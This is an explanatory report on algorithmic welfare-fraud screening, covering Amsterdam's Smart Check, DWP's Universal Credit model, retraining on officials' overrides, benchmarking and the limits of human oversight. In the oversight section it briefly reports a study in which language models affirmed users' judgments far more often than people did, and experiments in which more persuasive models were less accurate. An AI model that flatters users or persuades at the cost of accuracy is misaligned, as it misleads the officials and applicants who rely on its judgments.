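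In simulations with 3,000 repetitions, Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighting did the most harm to small groups with a high base rate. When such a group made up a fifth of the population, the model's rate of missed cases in it rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this deterioration rather than from better results for the other group. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an office that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm. With a decision tree model, the two groups had almost equal rates of missed cases before reweighting, but their rates differed by 4.3 percentage points afterward.

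They were considering medical screening, where a missed case may go untreated. In a fraud check, a lower score spares people an investigation, so the harm falls on the group whose scores rise. Their simulated labels were also accurate. If Amsterdam's labels exaggerated the risk for non-Western applicants, reweighting may have corrected a distortion instead of creating one.

Smart Check also differed from the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues in that it didn't use nationality as a variable. Reweighting could act only through variables related to nationality, such as the number of addresses, and they warn that its effects may then differ from those in the simulations. Changing how the model treats such a variable affects everyone with the same value, whatever their nationality.

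In the city's new test, Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, as were Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the bias against men, which the city made no attempt to correct, persisted. Lighthouse Reports found that the difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged before reweighting, and that gap grew too. The city later said that it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

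These before-and-after figures should be treated with caution because the city couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases when it reran its analysis for the journalists. The new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they were in the same direction.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July, with September as the end date. Pulitzer Center reports that officials had set March as the start. The register entry describes the result as undecided, so its dates may be the planned ones.

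The sources also disagree about what people did during the pilot. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the register entry, an enforcement employee checked each flag before a full investigation began, and income staff could still refer applications the model had passed. The difference matters because without an independent review of unflagged applications, the city couldn't know how many cases the model missed.

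Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them, and its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The city would therefore have found more problems, but only by investigating more blameless people. If 45% of investigations find a problem, going from 70 investigations to 100 finds about 14 more problems and investigates about 16 more people without finding one.

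The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Caseworkers also erred more often against women and Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which fits the mismatch between the training cases and real applicants. The change in the bias is harder to explain. The city had balanced the model using one set of people and then applied it to another, where it wasn't guaranteed to stay balanced.

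Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The same percentage difference would be less likely to occur by chance if there were more wrongful flags.

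### Why the city stopped, and whether it should have

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the date as autumn 2024, but the earlier date fits the account of the council meeting.) He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that a pilot had shown to be heavily biased. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

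Some of the people who built Smart Check thought it needed more tuning, and De Koning wanted about 12 more months. There is a good case for this, because the most obvious fault was easy to fix. Raising the threshold would have led to fewer investigations and probably made the remaining flags more accurate. The team could also have retrained the model on a random sample of applications to address the mismatch directly. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, argues that any solution requires trial and error, and asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers.

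Critics thought tuning could not settle the question. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that balancing the results for migrants overall could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. Testing for this quickly becomes impractical. Dividing 1,600 applications by sex, nationality, parenthood and one age cut-off produces 16 groups averaging 100 people each. If the model wrongly flags ten people in one group and 15 in another, nobody can tell whether the difference is due to bias or luck.

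De Zwart also objected to judging people by predictions at all, and no change to the record weights would address that objection. Council member Elisabeth IJmker thought the city had skipped political questions, such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. Council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had chosen which errors to equalise.

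Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights by Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology. She similarly concluded that fairness measures can show the size of a difference between groups but not whether there is a good reason for it. She added that there are countless ways to equalise a number between groups, many of which have nothing to do with the reason for equalising it. She still thinks algorithmic fraud detection should be possible in some cases if developers do it properly, though it may not be worth the expense.

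The critics are right that tuning can't settle which of the four measures to use, because each protects different people. But that doesn't show that Smart Check was beyond repair. The pilot tested one version, with a badly placed threshold, on a modest number of applicants. The city had good reason to stop using that version, but the pilot is much weaker evidence about what a better-trained one could do.

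It also provides little evidence about whether applicants are better off without the model. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody has tried to correct that bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

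## Using officials' decisions to correct the model after launch

Amsterdam abandoned its model after one pilot. An office that continues to use its model can keep correcting it, because officials who read files and talk to applicants learn things the developers didn't know. If an official finds out that our applicant has left her job and tells the people who maintain the model, that information could help everyone else whose tax record is out of date.

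### From an override to a new version

In the invented benefits office, the cycle could work like this:

1. The software logs the inputs, score and model version for each application, and the official logs the decision and the reason for it.
2. An experienced reviewer, who sees neither the score nor the decision, checks a sample of files to establish which ones really contain a serious error.
3. Analysts look for patterns. They might notice that 50 of the month's 1,000 flags come from outdated tax records.
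4. Developers propose a change to the data, record weights, variables or threshold.
5. A tester who didn't build the new version runs it and the old one on the same recent cases, none of which the developers used for training. The tester compares wrongful flags and missed cases in each group.
6. The manager responsible for the service approves or rejects the release. The office keeps the old version in case the new one does worse.

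The log has to preserve the inputs as they were when the model scored them. If the office overwrites our applicant's tax record with the correct one, analysts will later find a score of 74 and no income gap to explain it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep records.

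Who should approve a change is less settled. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, suggest a board of agency staff, academics and groups such as disability advocates to review tools and recommend revisions. They concede that the board would take scarce staff time and might not understand the operational details, and they leave open who makes the final decision. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that design choices make policy, including when a system is later changed. On that view, a technical manager could approve a repair to the tax data, but a new threshold or a new definition of "serious error" would need approval from someone who is responsible for the benefit.

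### Outcomes that nobody sees

Establishing the true outcome is the hardest step, because an office usually learns it only for the cases someone investigated. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Medical researchers have long known of a similar problem, which they call verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test.

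If the benefits office retrains its model on the month's 1,000 flagged applications, the training data will include the 400 errors the model caught but none of the 200 it missed. If most of the missed errors involve an undeclared partner, the new model will have few examples of such cases and will probably keep missing them. Testing the old model on the same files would hide the problem. The old model flagged every error in those files, so it would seem to catch 100% of errors instead of 67%.

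Fortunately, an error in a benefit claim exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so the office can find it by opening the file. If officials check a random 500 of the 9,000 unflagged applications, they should find about

500 × 200 / 9,000 = 11 errors.

Chance alone would make this number vary between about 5 and 17 in most months. The office doesn't know that the true total is 200, so it has to estimate it from the sample. If it finds 11 errors in 500 files, it would estimate 198 in 9,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 350. The model might therefore be catching between 53% and 80% of all errors. A year of monthly checks would narrow the estimate to between about 165 and 235 missed cases a month, provided nothing changed during the year.

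At six minutes a file, each monthly check takes 50 hours, half as long as officials spend on the flagged files. The estimate will also be too low if officials overlook some errors.

The office can use the 500 checked files for retraining if it gives each one a record weight of 18, because they stand for 9,000 files. The flagged files keep a weight of 1. But at a weight of 18, the 11 faulty files will strongly influence the model, which may learn accidental features of those few files. The office should therefore pool several months of checks before retraining.

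Statistical adjustments can't always replace random checks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who see facts that the algorithm lacks. Its method can then only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that selected and unselected cases with the same recorded data are alike, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. Random checks make both assumptions true by design.

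Fairness tests have the same problem. An office can compare flag rates between groups without knowing any outcomes, but it can't compare missed cases unless it checks people it didn't flag. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes using a second model to predict the unseen outcomes. In a benefits office, a second model trained only on investigated files could miss the same kinds of cases as the first.

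### When an override is the wrong label

Officials already decide every flagged case, so an office could use their decisions as labels for correcting the model. In the invented office, 420 of 1,000 labels would be wrong, because officials wrongly clear 60 flags and wrongly uphold 360. If the office re-examined every override but treated every upheld flag as correct, it would correct only 60 of the wrong labels.

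Retraining a model on a correct override can make it more likely to miss real errors. If developers simply label our applicant's file "no serious error", the next model will be trained on an example of an income gap without an error, and will give income gaps slightly less weight for everyone, including people who are hiding income. This adjustment is reasonable if the office can't get better tax data. Otherwise, the office should obtain newer records, or add the age of the record as a variable so that the model can give less weight to old records only.

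An official who clears people because they seem respectable has added no new facts. The office should have someone else re-examine those files, keep the official's labels out of the training data until that is done, and raise the problem with the official.

Another official may think money from relatives for a funeral shouldn't count as income, and so clear applicants who received it. Neither retraining nor discipline will settle this disagreement about policy. If policymakers agree with the official, the office has to relabel every past case that involved such a payment, whoever handled it.

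*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for clinical software, sorts overrides into five kinds that each need a different correction: context, judgment, workflow, protocol and capability. The paper also warns of "suppression bias", in which software stops making recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out. This could happen in a benefits office if the software learned from officials who skipped recommended interviews with an interpreter because interpreters were hard to book. Asking officials to pick a reason from a short list would help the office tell the kinds of override apart. Officials are unlikely to report their own prejudice, however, so analysts still need to compare override rates between groups.

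### How a model can confirm itself

Suppose half of the office's applications come from a city and half from nearby villages, and errors are equally common in both. The model flags more applications from the city, perhaps because officials used to investigate more people there. The office records every unflagged application as sound.

| | City | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
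| Actual errors | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged | 700 | 300 |
| Errors found | 280 | 120 |
| Recorded error rate | 5.6% | 2.4% |

A model retrained on these records will treat a city address as a sign of risk. It will then flag more city applications, and officials will find fewer of the errors in village applications. This can happen even if officials judge every file correctly.

Officials who defer to the model also make it look more accurate than it is. In the invented office, they uphold 70% of the model's flags, so if the office counts an upheld flag as correct, the model will seem to be right 70% of the time instead of 40%. If officials became more deferential, measured accuracy would rise even though the model hadn't changed.

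DWP hides both the score and the source of a referral, which protects against this kind of deference. But DWP trains its model on the outcomes of past advances, so an employee's mistaken refusal could still become a training label.

### Prospective benchmarking

Random checks of unflagged files show what the model misses, but not whether the office would do better without it. To find out, Engstrom and Ho propose *prospective benchmarking*. An agency that adopts a tool has officials decide a random set of cases without it, then compares those decisions with the assisted ones.

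The US Social Security Administration tested software that groups similar disability cases together by comparing branches that volunteered to use it with branches that refused. The volunteers may have improved because their managers were more committed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software.

If the invented office reserved 500 applications a month for officials to decide by hand, about 30 would contain a serious error. Officials uphold 340 of the 400 flagged errors, or 85%, and at that rate they would catch about 25 of the 30. They catch only 17 in an average 500 assisted applications because they never open the unflagged files. But deciding all 500 by hand takes 50 hours, while reviewing the 50 flagged files among 500 assisted applications takes five. The office could use the benchmark to weigh the eight extra errors caught against the 45 extra hours of work, although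 it would need several months of results to be sure the difference in errors caught wasn't chance. It could also check whether officials refuse fewer sound applications when no flag influences them.

The tool may change how reviewers behave. Engstrom and Ho warn that people used to software that flags certain errors may look only for those errors, and recommend including staff who worked for a long time before the tool was introduced. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to beat the tool, while those who support it may make less effort than usual. Having teams review the cases makes the results harder to distort, and extra effort is useful if it uncovers errors the model could learn to detect. Reviewing cases also maintains the skills officials would need if the office had to switch the model off.

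Benchmarking treats similar cases differently, which public bodies normally try to avoid. One applicant may be paid automatically while another with identical facts waits for an official, who might refuse her. She could reasonably object that her process was chosen at random.

Engstrom and Ho address a related objection, that an agency with a working system should use it for everyone. They accept that this objection is strongest when a tool has been thoroughly validated, but reply that agencies usually adopt AI before they know how well it works. The same reasoning applies in part to the applicant's complaint. Until the office knows which process is better, it isn't knowingly giving her the worse one, and every applicant has the same chance of being selected. Her treatment also depends already on which official opens her file.

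This defence weakens as evidence builds. Once the results are clear, the office should shrink the reserved set to the number of cases it needs to detect a change. It could also pay reserved applicants on time and complete the review afterwards. The same design would be much harder to defend for bail, because an unnecessary night in jail can't be undone.

Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress, the courts or the president could require benchmarking. They doubt that many agencies would volunteer, since an agency has more reason to advertise a tool's successes than to look for its failures.

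### What DWP measured

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances has been in use since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. An early internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports, but DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. The assessment that DWP published in July 2025 gives these figures, where 1 means no difference from the comparison group:

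| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP looked mainly at whether the two figures moved in the same direction. They did not for people aged 55 to 65. Couples passed the test because both of their figures were below 1, but the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP's test therefore seems to have missed the same fault in couples that appeared in the older age groups.

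Although the model was equally accurate for both groups, it referred non-UK nationals so much more often that wrongful referrals were more than twice as common among their requests as among those of UK nationals.

DWP also sends employees a random sample of low-risk requests, partly to monitor missed cases. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests, and reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the combined sample. If half of the combined sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the model's referrals, so the ratio could not exceed 2 except by chance. DWP may mean that it samples the same percentage of each group, which would make the combined sample resemble all requests.

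Even on that reading, the ratio doesn't show how much fraud the model misses. A model with a ratio of 2.9 that referred 2% of requests would catch about 6% of the fraud, while one that referred 20% would catch 58%.

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that employees rejected around 7,000 of the model's referrals over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. Other controls account for most of the fall in fraud involving advances. Amnesty International objects that DWP can't test the model for bias by race or gender because it lacks the data. DWP analyses a protected characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of the people involved, and only age met that standard among the people the model referred.

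DWP says it retrains the model when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. According to Trendall, DWP planned to describe the latest changes in an "effectiveness assessment". DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July, is about that assessment.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has also looked at the model. It visited DWP, saw classified data and decided to take no further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the data showed that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This is some reassurance, but proxies for nationality could remain, and others cannot check because the data is secret.

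IBTimes UK reports that DWP says it would consider alternatives to its newer model, which helps select claims for review, if the results are disappointing. Such a promise means more if the department decides before the trial what result would count as disappointing.

### When the population or the rules change

A model can get worse without anyone altering it, because the people it scores or the rules they must follow have changed. This is called *drift*. Suppose a factory near the office in our example closes and its former workers apply for help with rent. Their tax records all still show the jobs they lost, so flags rise from 1,000 to 1,800 a month. Correct flags rise only from 400 to 430, so the share that are correct falls from 40% to 24%.

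A rule change needs a different response. If the government raises the income limit, some past applications labelled "serious error" would be sound under the new limit. Retraining on more of these cases would reinforce the old rule, so the office has to relabel them or give them a record weight of zero.

Some signs of drift appear sooner than others. The office can count its flags every day, but it learns how many were correct only after officials investigate, and it needs random checks to see whether missed cases are rising. Flags may fall because fraudsters have learned to avoid them, even if fraud has not declined. Engstrom and Ho argue that a continuing benchmark can reveal both drift and this kind of adaptation.

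DWP's model was 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. The older group made up only 0.1% of the data. They could claim only through a younger partner or because they were moving from tax credits, an older benefit. DWP advises caution about the result because the group is so small, and doesn't attribute it to drift. But a model trained on earlier advances may have had few examples of people in this group to learn from.

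Software with fixed rules also needs maintenance. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a tool that applies Dutch welfare law to help caseworkers judge eligibility. Avola doesn't learn from data, so someone has to rewrite its rules when the law changes. In workshops with eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, the researchers identified deteriorating performance as a hazard that the city's public register of algorithms alone would not have revealed.

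### When a vendor controls the model

DWP can retrain its advances model itself because it has no outside supplier, but many agencies that buy software can't retrain theirs. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a 2018 study by Brauneis and Goodman, who asked 42 American agencies for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no access to the model or to the process for adjusting it. Mulligan and Bamberger also say that agencies usually have no say in how a system balances wrongful flags against missed cases. Contracts may have improved since the study.

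A vendor that builds a product on another company's language model may not know enough about that model. Punzi and colleagues warn that this can make it hard for the organisation using the product to oversee it.

To protect itself, an office needs to secure the right to own the logs, receive the raw scores and set the threshold itself before it signs a contract. None of this requires access to trade secrets. The office also needs notice of each new version and time to test it on its own cases, since an unannounced update could undo months of tuning. For tools whose workings remain secret, Engstrom and Ho suggest making benchmark results a performance standard that the contractor must meet. If the tool does worse than officials on the reserved cases, the office can demand a better version without proving why the old one fails.

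## Whether a human overseer can justify automated decisions

Many governments let software help decide who gets a benefit or faces an investigation, as long as a person oversees it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 does. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them. According to Green, policymakers hope to combine the accuracy and consistency of software with an official's discretion.

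The argument behind these policies has five steps:

1. Automated decisions contain errors and cannot take account of individual circumstances.
2. An official with the power to override a decision can correct both faults.
3. Officials will use that power well enough.
4. The official can answer for the result.
5. Therefore, an automated system with an overseer is acceptable where the same system alone would not be.

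A critic can dispute any of the four premises, or accept them all and deny that the conclusion follows.

### Officials make mistakes too

Defenders of automation answer the first premise by arguing that officials also make errors, and less predictably. In figures published in 2011 for the 15 most active judges in one US Social Security Administration office, some judges granted less than 10% of disability claims and others more than 90%. If the judges heard similar cases, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge got the file. A well-tested model would at least treat identical claims alike. Green accepts that algorithms have made some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants.

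But consistency only helps if the model is right. When the hypothetical benefits office relies on outdated tax records, its model wrongly flags every affected applicant. Fifteen officials with different habits would probably get some of those cases right.

A risk score can't take account of individual circumstances, because it has no place for evidence such as a letter from a former employer. A language model is much less limited, since it can read the letter and change its recommendation. But software can't settle which circumstances ought to count. Someone with authority over the benefit still has to decide whether money for a relative's funeral is income, and an individual caseworker may not have that authority either.

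### Why two checks can catch less than one

The second premise is that an official can correct the software's faults. Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for something an algorithm does badly, and assume the result will have the strengths of both. People and machines affect each other's work, so the combination can have problems that neither has alone.

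In the invented office, for example, the model flags 400 of the month's 600 serious errors. Officials recognise 85% of the errors in the applications they read, so they would catch 510 if they read all 10,000. If either the model or an official could refuse an application, the office would catch 570. But the office refuses an application only if the model flags it and an official upholds the flag, so it catches 340 errors, fewer than either would catch alone.

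In return, officials clear 240 people whom the model wrongly flagged, which may well be worth it. Because such effects come from combining a person and a machine, Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the two as one system. They say regulators have already done this successfully for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

### When checking the work means doing it again

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, raise a newer objection to the second premise. It concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models, which will attempt almost any task described in words. With a narrow tool, the official and the software do different jobs. For example, the tool produces a score of 74, and the official adds facts the tool didn't have, without needing to check its calculations. But if a language model turns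 a 60-page medical file into a one-page assessment, it has done the analysis the official would have done. To check whether the assessment leaves out something important, the official has to read the 60 pages. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can't have both the time savings and meaningful oversight.

They apply this only to "many of the tasks" that people propose for general-purpose AI. Checking takes about as long as doing the work when the official needs to know whether something is missing, but it can be much quicker when the software cites its evidence. Suppose the software cites a letter on page 12 that gives 3 March as our applicant's last day at work. An official can confirm this in seconds, although finding the date might have taken ten minutes. But the official still wouldn't learn of a letter on page 40 that says she was rehired in April.

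An office could also fully check only a random sample of the assessments. If each check takes 25 minutes, checking 1,000 assessments takes 417 hours, and checking 50 takes 21. If none of the 50 has a serious omission, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the assessments have one. That may be enough to decide whether to keep using the software, but it does little for the people in the unchecked files, as many as 60 of whom could have a misleading assessment.

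Relins and Birks would object that nobody can measure the accuracy of open-ended text, because there is no agreed standard for a correct assessment. This is convincing for an account of the risks facing a family, but less so when an office asks a language model a question with a definite answer, such as whether a letter gives an end date for a job, because officials can count the wrong answers. Relins and Birks insist that such a tool is still general-purpose AI, even when it is presented as a tool for one narrow task, and they are right that it keeps the model's biases and unreliable explanations. But how easily an official can check an answer depends on the question as well as the model.

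Relins and Birks also worry that fluent writing is hard to resist. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A benefits office has no reason to tune its software to persuade, so the experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary summaries. Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools where an agency can build them. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it on specific policing tasks.

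### Whether officials use the power well enough

Green mainly objects to the third premise. Green writes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. Policymakers justify oversight by appealing to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that it protects either. When official documents do mention research, they usually warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

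The evidence now looks more mixed than that. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, but the Colorado child-protection teams used a risk score well and probably did better than the score alone would have. An agency therefore shouldn't assume either that its own officials will oversee a system well or that they can't.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) defend oversight, provided that agencies fund it. They say overseers need time, training, relevant information and the support to overturn decisions. They also want benefit recipients to have a say in whether agencies adopt a system and how they design it. They don't regard oversight as a panacea, and think the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at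 all.

Their conditions are sensible, but they acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices or what training overseers need. They support the claim that oversight improves outcomes and limits bias by citing an article in which Green mostly argues the opposite.

This defence may also become impossible to disprove, because its supporters can blame any failure of oversight on the agency not spending enough. To avoid this, the invented office could commit in advance to giving officials 12 minutes per flagged file instead of six, and to suspending the model if they catch fewer than 70% of the errors planted in a test. The longer reviews would raise monthly review time from 100 hours to 200, still far below the 1,000 hours needed to spend six minutes on every application. An agency that bought its software to eliminate most of its caseworkers would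 have much less staff time for such reviews.

More time and training may still not be enough if officials work in isolation. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among officials, between officials and developers, and between officials and the people they make decisions about. For instance, an official puzzled by our applicant's tax record might ask a colleague who knows that these records can run months behind. Banks warns that a precise score or a confidently worded paragraph makes such conversations less likely. A language model may be a poor substitute for the colleague, since a study Banks cites found that leading models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did.

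Banks offers a theory drawn from sociology and doesn't test it in a public agency. The theory fits the results of the Colorado trial, where workers decided in teams, but the trial didn't compare teams with people working alone.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Green also objects that oversight policies make questionable systems look legitimate, while agencies and vendors pass the blame for failures to the staff who operate them. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because an official can be blamed for a decision without being able to answer for it. Suppose the invented office allows 90 seconds per file, and the official whose name is on our applicant's refusal never had time to open the letter that would have changed the decision. When she complains, the vendor says its tool only gives advice, and the manager says the official had the final say.

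One reply is that the institution that deployed the system should be responsible. Gabon's digital economy minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, took this position on AI agents that harm citizens at a meeting in Dubai, and added that accountability would therefore "always be tied to a human", according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). But an institution employs many people, and the person named on the letter is the easiest to find.

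A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. The official would answer for ignoring a letter they had time to read, the manager for the 90-second limit, and the data maintainers for the outdated tax records. This rule keeps a weaker version of the premise, that somebody can answer for each wrong decision, though often not the overseer.

### Other reasons to involve a person

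Under this argument, one official must correct errors, consider individual circumstances and take responsibility. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person in the loop may have. The table shows how they apply to the invented office.

| Role | What the official does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notices that the tax record is out of date and pays the applicant |
| Resilience | Stops the system when a corrupted file produces thousands of wrongful flags |
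| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Listens to the applicant and treats her as more than a score |
| Accountability | Takes responsibility for a wrongful refusal |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that a person was involved |
| Friction | Slows the process down, so that fewer faulty decisions go out before someone notices |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might have replaced |
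| Interface | Helps the applicant deal with the system |

An official can fail in one role and succeed in another. Suppose an official listens to the applicant for 20 minutes, explains the refusal and apologises, but still believes the tax record. The official has failed to correct the error but has treated her with respect, and she now knows which fact to dispute on appeal. Another official might read the letter and pay her without speaking to her. That corrects the error, but she gets no hearing or explanation.

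The roles can also conflict. An official who spends the day defending decisions to applicants may become reluctant to reverse them. Friction requires no expertise, since a two-day delay before each refusal would provide it, but it defeats the purpose of software that an agency bought for its speed.

Studies of how accurately people override algorithms test only the corrective role, so they don't show that a person is useless in other roles. But respectful treatment does little for someone who loses her home because of a mistake. Crootof and colleagues therefore ask policymakers to make clear which role they want a person to fill. The office can then give that person what the role requires.

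If software decides more accurately than officials, some defenders of automation would let it decide and have the agency guarantee applicants a conversation with someone who listens. Applicants would have a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. This could work well for people who mainly want to understand what happened, but it would frustrate the man whose relatives sent him money for a funeral, because he needs to tell someone who can change the result.

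### Approval before adoption

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on an overseer being able to correct everything wrong with the system. Green argues that an agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, whether or not a person oversees it. If a fraud model treated foreign nationality as a sign of guilt, foreigners would face more suspicion than their neighbours even if an official cleared every innocent person it flagged.

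The conclusion also compares the supervised system only with the same system unsupervised, but the office could instead have officials decide every application. With its overseers, the office makes 620 wrong decisions a month. Officials who read every file would miss 90 of the 600 serious errors, so they would make fewer mistakes overall if they wrongly refused fewer than 530 (5.6%) of the 9,400 sound applications. Reading every file would take ten times as long, but unless an office has measured its officials' error rate, it can't tell whether the model and its overseers are an improvement on officials deciding alone.

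Green proposes to replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It would need evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that any planned oversight works. It would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm.

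An agency can gather some of this evidence before launch by testing its officials on files with planted errors. Officials may behave differently after two years of routine, so the agency would still need the continuing benchmark that Engstrom and Ho recommend. It should also test officials who work without the model. Green's rule puts the burden of proof on agencies that adopt an algorithm, but the spread among the disability judges suggests that unaided officials deserve the same scrutiny.

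Public approval is harder to arrange. Amsterdam consulted a council that included benefit recipients, then went ahead despite its objections, so a review needs the power to stop a project. But if the whole electorate has that power, a majority that distrusts benefit claimants might approve a harsh system. The written justification Green proposes offers some protection if someone other than the agency checks it, because an algorithm that violates fundamental rights should then be rejected before any vote.

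### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan that seemed to remove the human overseer. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes a two-year project to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said AI models could already carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". The government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they made the change.

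Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, called the plan reckless, arguing that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices. Two of their examples, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt, don't quite fit because both systems had people in them, so they are evidence against weak overseers as well as against having none. A better example is Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses' assessments of home care. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that some severely disabled people lost 20–50% of their care before courts intervened.

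The government has since described a more cautious plan. In May, The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) reported that the first four agents would work on procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, mostly by helping staff. In October the minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said that no agent would be allowed to make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood. According to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), officials had examined all government services, found about 70% of them suitable for some use of AI and excluded the rest. To deliver half of all services through agents, the government would have to use them in about five of every seven services it considers suitable.

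The target has also become easier to meet. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the version the Cabinet approved in November as a move to models "supported by" AI agents across 50% of operations, services and procedures. An office where an official decides and an agent gathers the documents could count towards this. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's chief information officer, had said that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users.

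The livelihood rule bars agents from making the riskiest decisions, so it doesn't rely on an overseer to make those decisions acceptable. Green would also ban some uses entirely, but would give the public a say in which ones, whereas officials in the Emirates made that choice themselves.

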